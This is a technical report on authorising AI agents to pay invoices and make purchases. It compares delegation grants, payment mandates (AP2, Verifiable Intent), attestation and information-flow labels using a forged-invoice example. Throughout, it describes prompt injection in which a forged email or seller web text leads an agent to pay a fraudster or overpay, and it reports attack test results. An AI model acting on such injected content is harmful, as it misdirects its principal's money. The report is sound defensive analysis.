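The finance manager may need to cancel a delegation quickly, for example after discovering that the agent has paid a forged invoice. Lampson and colleagues let delegations expire after about 30 minutes unless the person who made them renews them. If she stopped renewing at a random moment, the agent could keep making payments for another 15 minutes on average and 30 at most.

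Short-lived grants need a system that is always online to renew them, and such a system is harder to secure. Lampson and colleagues solve this by requiring two statements. The finance manager could sign a month-long grant with a key she keeps offline, and a company server could countersign it every few minutes. An attacker who took over the server could delay her grant's cancellation but couldn't create a new grant.

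An agent that pays invoices overnight has to keep its authority when no user is present. Lampson and colleagues considered this problem for long computations and proposed a highly available program that would renew credentials on the user's behalf, but they had not worked out the details.

Payment grants are easier to cancel because the payment service handles every use of them. The service can look up "grant 71" in a database of valid grants before each payment, so deleting the entry cancels the grant and every narrower version that agents have made from it. This requires a central record, which distributed systems try to avoid, but a payment service presumably keeps one anyway.

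Revoking authority is more complicated when several people have delegated to the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid. If the finance manager and the head of purchasing had both authorised the invoice agent, cancelling only the finance manager's grant wouldn't stop it. A service that follows this rule should tell her when she cancels that the agent still has access.

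### Chains of agents

Suppose the finance manager asks a main agent to "pay this week's invoices", and the agent gives each invoice to a helper. By the time a payment request reaches the service, her instruction has become an amount and an account number. The service can verify the chain of signatures but may have no record of what she wanted.

Two recent proposals, both covered by Zhou and Zhang, try to limit the authority each agent in a chain receives. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls. According to Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, checking AIP's tokens took less than a millisecond in a real system with several agents. CAPMAS semantically compares the task with the available permissions to select the ones an agent needs, then puts them in a macaroon that later agents can only narrow.

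Narrowing prevents a helper from using the main agent's full authority, so a helper with a credential for one €4,800 invoice can't pay ten others. But narrowing doesn't correct the main agent's mistakes. If the main agent has been deceived by the forged email, it may give the helper a credential that only allows a payment of exactly €4,800 to account N. The helper would then pay the fraudster, even though the credential is as narrow as a payment credential can be.

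Only restrictions set before any agent read the email protect the company. The finance manager's list of accounts is one, and it stays in force throughout the chain because no agent can remove it. She could also include a reference to the approved purchase orders, so the payment service can compare the helper's request with something closer to her original purpose.

Delegation chains also create timing problems. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper may continue after the main agent has changed its plan, or repeat an operation because it never received the result of the first attempt. An unchanged credential would permit both. Limiting the credential to one payment per invoice would prevent a duplicate payment, and having it expire after a few minutes would limit how long an abandoned helper could continue.

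### Authority inferred from a request

The finance manager is unlikely to write cryptographic caveats herself. South and colleagues propose letting people state permissions in ordinary language and having software translate them into precise rules. CAPMAS similarly derives an agent's permissions from its task.

A valid signature can hide a mistake in translating a user's instruction into permissions. If a model decides that "Pay this week's invoices" covers payments to new accounts and software signs the result, the payment service will receive valid proof of a permission that nobody gave. Preventing later agents from widening the permission doesn't fix this, because the original permission was already too wide.

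A safer arrangement lets a model's interpretation narrow an existing grant but never create or extend one. The finance manager's standing grant might cover 40 accounts, and the model might reduce it to the six suppliers with invoices due this week. If the model chose wrongly, a genuine payment might fail or the agent might keep access to a supplier it didn't need, but the agent still couldn't pay an account outside the original 40.

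When a user grants an agent new authority, she should see the exact rule before her key signs it. A rule such as "Pay this week's invoices, up to €5,000 each, to these six accounts" is short enough to read and leaves the payment service nothing to interpret. Payment mandates are signed statements of this kind, with standard fields for what an agent may buy or pay.

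## Authority signed in advance: payment mandates

If a purchase falls within the limits of a signed payment mandate, the payment service can allow it without a challenge. If it doesn't, the service can refuse it or ask the principal to approve it.

The best-documented scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and requires developers to treat every agent and language model as a potential attacker.

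### When the principal is present

AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account to charge. It goes to the "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, and sometimes to the card network. A purchase has six steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a digest of the signed basket, so nobody can use the payment for a different one.
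3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that ordinary code controls, shows the drafts to the principal. She authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and it signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the current basket. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
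6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

Fixed code has to make all of these checks, even where a company uses an AI agent to handle the conversation.

In step 3, AP2 allows either the principal or the agent's provider to sign. The principal signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the seller trusts. If the provider signs instead, it obtains her consent and uses its own key, which the agent must not be able to access. AP2's sample mandates use a provider's key. An auditor checking such a mandate would learn that the provider vouched for her consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature from her own device.

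AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this exchange, because the principal sees and approves the final basket anyway. Mandates are more useful when the principal is absent.

### When the principal is absent

Version 0.2 added purchases made while the principal is absent. She signs an "open" mandate in advance, which sets limits on the purchase instead of listing a finished basket. It also contains the agent's public key and usually an expiry time. Before she signs, the agent must tell her what it thinks she wants it to buy. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key and presents both mandates. The seller and the credential provider check the signatures and check the purchase against every limit that concerns them.

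AP2 defines limits on the payee, amount, payment method, date, payment frequency and total budget, among others. It also defines limits on the sellers and items in the basket. The basket must contain every item the mandate calls for and nothing else. If the mandate calls for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks, a basket with both a red pair and a blue pair of shoes fails, and so does a basket without socks. A misdirected agent therefore can't add a gift card to an otherwise correct order.

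The agent can show a seller only the part of a mandate that the seller needs. If the finance manager permits 40 suppliers, each can check that its own name is on the list without seeing the other 39. This is simpler than using a zero-knowledge proof to keep the list private, although the seller learns its own entry.

### One mandate and three purchases

AP2's sample mandate lets an agent spend up to $200 on one pair of limited-edition shoes, from one shop, within an hour. The agent finds them for $199. A company would often want something longer-lasting. Suppose the finance manager signs this mandate for printer toner on 1 January:

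| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | One box of toner, with either of two product codes |
| Price | Up to €200 per purchase |
| Sellers | Supplier A or supplier B |
| Frequency | Once a month, at most six times |
| Total budget | €700 |
| Delivery | Within five days |
| Expiry | 30 June |

AP2 has no delivery limit, but it lets companies define new kinds of limit, and this company has agreed on one with supplier A. The agent buys a box from A for €190 in January and another in February. It then attempts three more purchases:

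| Purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March: one box from A for €190 | Passes | The total rises from €380 to €570, and the purchase meets every other limit |
| April: one box from B for €185 | Needs the finance manager | B's software doesn't recognise the delivery limit |
| May: one box from A for €190 | Fails | The total would reach at least €760 |

In April, supplier B has to treat the unfamiliar limit as unmet. It returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, which can serve as a step-up challenge. In that case, the finance manager sees the actual basket and approves or refuses it. In May, the credential provider knows exactly what is wrong and can return `invalid_mandate`, which ends the attempt. The agent would then have to ask the finance manager for a new mandate.

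A purchase can also go back to the person for other reasons. A seller can insist on her confirmation if it isn't sure it can supply what she wants, for example because the mandate doesn't name a specific product. Her bank can use its existing security checks, which she has to complete on a trusted surface. AP2 listed step-up challenges from users and merchants among the features of its first version. But these checks are mostly optional, so if the purchase meets every limit and nobody objects, the agent can complete it without her.

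The €4,800 invoice fits this scheme less well than the toner does. AP2 describes a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, with no field for a bank account, so a mandate that named only the supplier might not prevent payment to the new account. The company could define a limit on accounts, as it did for delivery, and a payment service that didn't recognise the limit would have to treat it as unmet. The invoice would then go back to the finance manager.

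### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out three layers of signed statements, each of which names the key that may sign the next:

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The principal's identity, part of the card number and her device's key | About a year |
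| 2, principal present | Her device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, principal absent | Her device | Limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, principal absent | The agent | The basket for the seller and the payment for the network | About 5 minutes |

The second and third layers serve the same purposes as AP2's open and closed mandates. For the toner order, the main practical difference is how long the authority lasts. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but its example of a recurring payment runs for 12 monthly purchases. Under Verifiable Intent, the finance manager would have to sign again at least every 30 days. That gives her a regular chance to reconsider, but she may come to sign the renewals without reading them.

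Verifiable Intent separates limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's brand, colour or size. If the principal asks for size 9 shoes, the description alone won't stop a purchase in size 6, so the list of permitted items has to distinguish the sizes.

Its limits also concern the transaction itself. An individual IETF draft proposes further limits based on conditions in the outside world, which could include "pay only if the goods have arrived". The payment would need signed evidence of the condition before it could go ahead.

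### Versions and adoption

AP2 is at version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, Google had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, by May. Two FIDO working groups are developing standards from both schemes, and Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments.

There is more evidence that large companies support payment mandates than that people use them. AP2's sample code uses mock payment providers, and its documentation places "truly agentic" transactions in the near future. In March, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the coming months. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey,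 2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their agent payment systems work together.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that in October EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, was still developing a way to share what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. Sellers, banks and card networks did not routinely exchange that information.

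### How well the limits hold

Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference code with their set of attacks on approvals. Three of the twelve attacks targeted the binding between a mandate and a payment, and the code rejected all three:

- An attacker can't add a second amount that cancels out the first, because a payment has only one amount field.
- A misleading display name doesn't redirect the money, because the code matches the seller's identifier.
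- An agent can't stretch a mandate to a different payee or currency once the mandate has fixed them.

Seven other attacks didn't apply to AP2, and the remaining two partly succeeded. One of these exploited the sample approval screen, which shows a name the seller chose, while the mandate binds the seller's identifier. Two sellers can therefore look the same to the principal. A company can fix this with a better screen.

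The other partial success concerned budgets. The reference code adds up past spending only if the developer stores it and supplies it with each check. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if their sum exceeds it. In the toner example, the May purchase would go through because €190 is less than €700, with the signed mandate intact and every signature valid.

Kodathala and colleagues classify both problems as matters for the developer. AP2's written rules do require the verifier to keep a running total. The tests ran on local code with placeholder data, so they can't show how many real payment services keep count correctly.

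Jiang and colleagues (2026) formally analysed four payment protocols and found consistency problems. Some are also apparent from simply reading AP2's documentation. To prevent double spending, the agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Taken literally, this rule would forbid the monthly purchases that the frequency limit is meant to allow.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price limit in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and its example budget is 1000.00, apparently in whole dollars. If one developer wrote a budget in cents and another's software read it as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

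### Keeping a running total

Checking a price cap requires only the mandate and the purchase, but checking a budget also requires a record of every earlier payment, which someone has to maintain.

In AP2, the credential provider adds a payment to the total when it approves the payment mandate, before the seller checks the basket. In the April purchase, it might count €185 towards the budget before supplier B returned its error. That error goes to the agent, so the provider might never learn that it should subtract the €185. If the finance manager then approved the basket directly, her new mandate would be separate from the open one, and the payment wouldn't count towards the €700. A company that wants a firm limit on toner spending has to count both purchases made under the open mandate and those the manager approves directly.

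Changing a mandate can also reset the count of what an agent has spent. The payments company Dakota explains in its documentation that its customers used to have to cancel a mandate and create another to change a limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget. They can now amend the mandate and keep the running total. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and its principal raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

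Simultaneous payments are harder to handle. Suppose an agent has €200 left and sends two requests for €150 at once. If the service checks both before recording either, both pass and the agent spends €300. Under AP2, the ordinary code around the agent's model is not supposed to sign overlapping purchases. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. An attacker who controlled the agent's whole computer could probably remove the safeguard in the agent's code, so a company should insist that providers and networks reject overlapping mandates.

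### Authority records and atomic limits

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a stricter system for company payments. They work for ChainIT, which sells it. Their design handles a payment in five steps:

1. The company keeps a numbered series of authority records, which state who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. An agent's grant refers to one of these records.
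2. When the agent proposes a payment, fixed rules compare it with the current record and recent evidence. If the finance manager has lost her authority since she made the grant, the agent can't rely on it.
3. The company's policy turns the results into a decision, such as allow, reject or "step-up". The decision applies to a digest of the exact payment, including the destination.
4. The system reserves the money against the agent's limit.
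5. It issues a credential for that payment alone, and the payment system accepts the credential once.

The reservation in step 4 is "atomic", meaning the system checks the limit and sets the money aside in one indivisible operation. With €200 left, the first request for €150 reduces the available amount to €50, so the second fails. A developer could add the same safeguard to AP2 by having the credential provider reserve money for each payment and release it if the seller refuses.

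A mandate records what the principal authorised when she signed it, but she may later leave the company or lose her budget. The design by Blackburn and colleagues therefore also lets the company decide how recent its information must be. For a low-risk payment, the system can rely on a stored copy of the agent's status, while a high-risk payment can require a live check.

A person with authority of their own must always approve a payment to a new payee or a changed destination, using a biometric check tied to that exact payment. The €4,800 invoice would therefore go to the finance manager even though it is below the agent's limit, and she would still need to phone the supplier.

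The paper works through an example scenario but has no testing section. The limits would cover only payments that passed through the same reservation system. If the agent could pay by company card through another service, that spending would not be counted.

### What a valid mandate leaves open

Aviv and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid signature does not show that a purchase reflects the user's intent. Under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate, so it can contain the same translation mistakes as any other signed grant. If the finance manager asks for "the usual toner" and signs a mandate with the wrong product code, the purchase of the wrong toner will pass every later check because it matches the mandate.

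Even an accurate mandate leaves the agent some choice, which an attacker can influence. Text on a seller's website could persuade the agent to pay €200 for a box that the other supplier sells for €150. AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to bound the worst case. With a budget of €700, the agent could make at most three such purchases, overpaying by €150 in total. All the money would still go to known suppliers for toner.

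A mandate's limits also matter if a purchase is later disputed. AP2 presents signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, but leaves liability rules to the payment networks. If the finance manager had signed a mandate for any payment up to €5,000, the records could correctly show that a fraudulent payment was within its terms, which might support the payment service's case more than hers.

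### How tight a mandate should be

Many people don't want to sign a broad mandate. In a Mastercard report, only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that payment companies were racing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitated to let agents spend their money. Mastercard's Pablo Fourez expects people to become more confident as they use agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

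Requiring approval for every purchase isn't necessarily safer, because people who see many prompts often approve bad requests. A mandate for one exact invoice would make clear what the finance manager had agreed to, but she would have to sign one for every monthly bill. A mandate for any payment up to €5,000 would spare her those interruptions but would be useless as a challenge, like any grant limited only by amount.

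A more useful mandate fixes the details a fraudster would need to change and leaves room for those that vary in ordinary business. For supplier invoices, the finance manager could fix the payee accounts and let the amounts and dates vary within limits, so an electricity bill that rose from €900 to €1,100 would go through. For toner, the sellers and products matter more than a €10 change in price.

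She could test a draft mandate on last year's payments before signing it. She could probably handle the interruptions if it would have sent back three genuine payments in a month, but if it would have sent back sixty, she should check which limit caused them. She could raise a price cap for known suppliers and accept the risk of some overcharging, but she should keep the list of accounts.

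## Attestation of the agent and of its inputs

A payment mandate can name the key an agent must sign with, but the signature doesn't show what software is using the key. Someone may have replaced the agent's model or given it a new tool since the finance manager signed the mandate. Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running, or about where its inputs came from. Attestation of software is better developed, but attestation of inputs is more useful for the €4,800 invoice.

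### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general model. The attester is the system that has to prove its condition, the verifier judges the proof, and the relying party acts on the verifier's judgement. In one of their examples, a bank's system refuses to transact with a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state. For the invoice, the exchange could go as follows:

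1. The agent asks to make the payment. The payment service, as the relying party, demands an attestation and passes on a nonce, an unpredictable value that the verifier has just generated.
2. A protected component of the agent's machine measures the software, usually by computing a digest of each part. It signs the digests and the nonce with a key that the measured software can't read. This signed package is the evidence.
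3. The payment service forwards the evidence to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, relying on a statement from the manufacturer. It also checks the nonce and compares the digests with a list of approved values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a simple pass or a detailed description. The payment service then applies its own rules to the result.

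Alternatively, the agent can get a result from the verifier in advance and show it to several services, like a passport.

The nonce proves that the machine signed the evidence after the verifier generated the nonce. But the digests in the evidence may be older, for example if the machine measured its software only at startup. The software could also change just after the machine signs. So each service has to decide how old a measurement it will accept.

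Some of the standard formats for attestation are still drafts. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites RFC 9711 (a 2025 standard for attestation tokens) and two drafts from May 2026 for attestation results.

### What a service could measure

Software shouldn't attest to its own integrity, so each layer of a machine measures the next one before starting it. For an agent, the lowest layer would be a hardware enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operating system can't read or alter.

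| Layer | What a measurement could show | Can a service get it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware enclave | Genuine hardware is protecting the agent's memory | Yes, on suitable servers |
| Runtime and agent code | The agent is running the approved program | Yes |
| Model weights | The model is the one the company approved | Yes if the model runs in an enclave, but rarely if it sits behind a provider's interface |
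| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions have not changed | Yes, as a digest |
| Tool list | The agent has only the approved tools | Yes for local tools, while a remote tool needs its own attestation |
| Policy version | The approved rules restrict the agent's actions | Yes, if the runtime enforces and reports them |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that covers most of these layers. Omega runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 chips that can protect data in use. A user sends a request with a nonce and gets back the answer and a signed report. The report covers the agent's code, the model, any extra weights that customise it, the policies, the user's input and the answer itself.

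Starting a separate protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds per agent, so Omega runs many agents in one and reuses the measurements of parts that haven't changed. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that, if the hardware's own reports are sound, an answer with a valid report came from a genuine Omega system in the required configuration.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a simpler, more limited check that compares the model, the tools and a digest of the system prompt with approved versions before each run. One process does both the measuring and the checking, so the simulation produces no signed report. A payment service at another company would need a signed report because it can't rely on the agent's machine to check itself. The simulation also doesn't repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later, so an altered one could go unnoticed.

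A developer could instead attest only a safety check. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), an enclave signs a measurement of an open-source guardrail program together with a digest of the input and the response. Anyone can then confirm that the guardrail ran on that input. For the invoice, this would prove that a fraud filter examined the request, but not that its result was correct.

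### Client attestation in OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a draft form of attestation for OAuth that had reached consensus in the OAuth working group by October 2026. Each installed copy of a program creates a key pair. A "client attester", normally the developer's own server, checks that copy and signs a statement containing its public key. The program shows the statement to a service and proves that it holds the matching private key.

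The draft defines two errors that can serve as step-up challenges. A service returns `use_attestation_challenge` to send a fresh value for the program to sign, and `use_fresh_attestation` to reject the attester's statement as too old. The difference matters because a program can reuse one statement many times, and a new signature doesn't make the statement any newer. The draft's sample statement is valid for 24 years, which is only an illustration, but a payment service that wants to know about recent changes to an agent should set a much shorter limit.

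The draft doesn't specify what the attester must check, so an attester might examine evidence from an enclave or only confirm that the program has logged in. Looker and colleagues therefore advise services to rely on a statement only as far as they trust the attester to make it.

### What a valid attestation proves

At its best, an attestation proves that a specific piece of software, in a specific configuration, holds a specific key. An impostor can't produce that evidence, a key that never leaves the enclave is hard to copy, and an altered runtime has a digest that doesn't match the expected one.

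Attestation also helps when the host is compromised, while reauthenticating the agent does not. An attacker who controls the operating system can't change the code in the enclave without changing its measurement, but can still give the unaltered agent a forged email.

Prompt injection also gets past attestation, because it arrives as data and leaves the digests of the code, weights and system prompt unchanged, even when the agent is about to pay a fraudster. As with reauthentication, the check can't distinguish a compromised agent from a sound one (t equals f). Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, reflects this limit. It uses attestation against tampered models and tools, but relies on policies on the agent's actions against prompt injection.

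Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about laptops. A company may want to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so a laptop must be authorised as well as healthy to get access.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation to behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stay within limits derived from the agent's authorised job. A similar system might detect the invoice agent starting to read personnel files, but it would probably not flag the €4,800 payment, since paying invoices is the agent's job.

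### Assumptions behind the evidence

The verifier has to trust the hardware manufacturer. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other, but a service that uses it still has to trust both companies. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude physical attacks, but in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers got past the protections of Intel and AMD enclaves. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence when the person who controls the building is a suspect. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can limit its trust to specific devices, such as those on the company's own premises.

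Many agents also use a model that its provider hosts and won't release. A digest can identify the weights without revealing them, but the provider has to run the model on suitable hardware and publish the approved digest. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) says that enclaves are unavailable for most models that developers reach through a cloud interface, and suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This could expose a substitution, but the auditor would need access to the same model and a way to allow for ordinary variation in its answers. It would also be hard to use in a payment service that has to decide within seconds.

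Frequent updates also cause failures, because changing one word of the system prompt changes its digest, and the agent then fails attestation until someone approves the new digest. If the company automatically approves whatever the developer releases, the agent rarely fails, but the attestation proves only that the developer released the software. A company could reasonably approve small runtime changes automatically but test each new model before letting it make payments.

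The evidence can also reveal too much. If a report names an old software version, an attacker can use it to work out which weaknesses to try. If an agent shows the same key to many services, those services can combine their records and track its user. Looker and colleagues recommend using a different statement and key for each service, with rounded timestamps so that services can't match statements issued together.

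Small developers may be shut out because, under the OAuth draft, a service accepts statements only from attesters it already knows and trusts, and the draft does not specify how an attester earns that trust. A large company can presumably negotiate it with a payment service more easily than a single programmer can. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access as an alternative to exclusion. A payment service could let an unattested agent pay small amounts to known accounts, which would do little harm to the developer or the company.

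### Labels that record where data came from

Evidence about the account number would be more useful to the payment service. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and updates the labels as a program uses the data.

The simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the agent derives z from x and y, z gets the combined label:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means taking the more restrictive of two labels, so combining T and U gives U. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. If the agent combines a purchase order from the company with an email from a stranger, the label on the result lists both the company and the stranger.

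Language models make this difficult because any part of a model's input may affect any part of its output. If the agent's main model reads the email, everything it writes afterwards has to count as untrusted. CaMeL, a system from 2025, avoids this by using two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The "privileged" model sees the finance manager's request, "Pay this week's invoices", but not the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts their details and pays them.
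2. A "quarantined" model reads each email and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it can't pay anyone.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and records that these details came from an email.
4. Before the payment, the code checks the labels on the details against a policy.

Text in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can supply the wrong account number, and the program will then carry out the right steps with the fraudster's details. The policy in step 4 has to catch this, for example by requiring a trusted account number.

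*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. FIDES hides untrusted data from the main model by default, but the model can choose to read it, which tightens the restrictions on what the model does next. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to one item from a fixed list. For example, the quarantined model could use the email to choose among the finance manager's 40 approved accounts. A malicious email might make it choose the wrong supplier's account, but couldn't add an account to the list.

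### Security and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The basic agent in the table puts everything it reads into one model's input. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful injections in all four test environments | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 98.8% |
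| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 52.5% |

The policy checks stopped every attack that would have violated the policies, for both agents. FIDES's main contribution was to make the checks interfere less with the agent's work. But an agent that completes about half of its banking tasks would still be of little use to an accounts department.

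Many of the failures were intended, since some banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Paying an emailed invoice is a similar task. Better models reduce the other failures. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same checks, compared with 8% with GPT-4o.

The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. The policies also don't stop an attack that only changes the content of a summary.

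*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in task completion from such systems at up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because an undefended agent can act without restriction in the test, whereas a company would probably make a person approve its important actions. It is better to compare how many approvals each agent needs.

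Simple label tracking reduced human approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when planning, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing label-tracking agents. These counts come from tests without attacks and assume that the person approves every request, so they don't show whether people would catch a bad one.

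Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsing the whole invoice email would be dangerous, however. If the finance manager did so because it looked genuine, the new account number would become trusted too. She should call the supplier first, then endorse only the account number.

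### Who must keep the labels honest

FIDES and CaMeL enforce their policies inside the agent's own software. The payment service would have to receive their labels with the request to use them in a step-up challenge. The agent's software could sign a statement such as "The account number came from an email sent by someone outside the company." The table shows how the service might respond.

| Where the account number came from | Label | Response |
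|---|---|---|
| The finance manager's own instruction | Trusted | Pay |
| The supplier's record, which only she can edit | Trusted | Pay |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Ask her to call the supplier |
| The supplier's record, after the agent copied the number from the email | Untrusted, if the record kept the label | Ask her to call the supplier |

Like the finance manager's signed list, the label can't show whether a change of bank details is genuine, but it can prevent an unnecessary phone call. If the finance manager had typed in the new account number herself, an alert for new accounts would still stop the payment, while a check of the label would let it through.

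Several parties have to do their jobs for the label to be reliable:

- The code that connects the agent to its tools has to label the data correctly. If it marks the whole mailbox as trusted, the policy won't stop the fraud.
- The runtime has to preserve the labels and apply the right policy. Attestation can help by showing that the approved labelling code signed the statement.
- The systems that store the data have to keep the labels, or the overeager agent's edit to the supplier's record will make the number look trusted.
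- Anyone who can endorse data has to check it first.

Proof that an email came from the supplier's address does not make its contents trustworthy, because a fraudster may have taken over the mailbox.

Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another, because the receiving agent may treat everything it receives as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data separately, with the labels attached.

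In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately and 0.0% when the labels passed between agents. The average gain from passing on the labels was small, but a payment system should still pass them on, since a fraudster can look for the rare attack that works. The remedy made agents less able to complete their tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

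For this invoice, the finance manager's signed list of accounts gives the same protection and requires less trust, because the payment service can check it without the agent's software. Labels are more useful where nobody can write a complete list in advance, such as a list of the people an agent may send a report to.

### When the evidence no longer applies

A company's reasons for trusting an agent can also go out of date. Suppose the company tested the invoice agent thoroughly before letting it pay up to €5,000, and the provider then replaced the model. The test report would still be genuine, but it would describe the agent running on the old model.

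Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing an agent's authority in such cases. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The old test report is valid but no longer applies. The company's policy could then reduce the agent's limit to €500, or let it prepare payments but not send them. If the new model passed the same tests, the agent could regain its authority, up to a ceiling set by the principal.

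An agent's authority can also fall even when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent under certain market conditions, and a severe disruption makes those tests a poor guide to what the agent will do. An invoice agent might similarly need a lower limit during a wave of fraud against the company's suppliers.

Changes to an agent's authority must also apply to payments that are already waiting. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, which goes up whenever the authority changes. If the system authorises a trade in epoch 41 and the agent's limit falls before the trade goes through, the epoch becomes 42. The trading system then rejects the old authorisation, and the agent has to ask again.

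Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in a simulated trading system, where it rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. This shows that the mechanism works in one setting, but not how well a company would identify the conditions its evidence depends on.

The system must also detect each relevant change. Attestation can help because a new model has a new digest. But if a provider changes a hosted model without telling anyone, the agent may keep its €5,000 limit based on tests that no longer apply. The company could ask the provider for notice of changes and repeat a small set of tests every day, including one with a forged invoice that lists a new account number.

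## One payment put through each kind of challenge

Suppose the payment service applies each challenge separately to the €4,800 invoice, once when the supplier has really changed banks and once when a fraudster wrote the email.

Five challenges give the same result in both cases. A fresh login shows that the agent holds its key, and runtime attestation shows that it is running approved software. A grant limited only by amount shows that the finance manager once permitted payments of this size. A free-text reason shows that the agent can write an explanation for the supplier's new bank. An approval prompt without the account number presents the finance manager with a €4,800 payment to a supplier she knows, so her approval shows only that she expected an invoice.

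A grant limited to known accounts, a request for a supporting record and an input label all stop the payment in both cases. The new account isn't on the signed list, no company record confirms it, and the label shows the account details came from an outsider's email. These checks show the service which fact is missing, but not whether the supplier has changed banks.

If the approval prompt shows the new account, the finance manager may notice the fraud, but people often approve bad requests even when they can see the exact details. Her phone call to the supplier is the only check whose result should differ between a real account change and a forged one.

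### Challenges against threats

The table is this report's own analysis. In every column, the service receives a request to pay €4,800 into a wrong account that the company has never used, and only the cause differs. "Stopped" means the payment fails if the assumption in the last column holds. "Reduced" means it sometimes fails.

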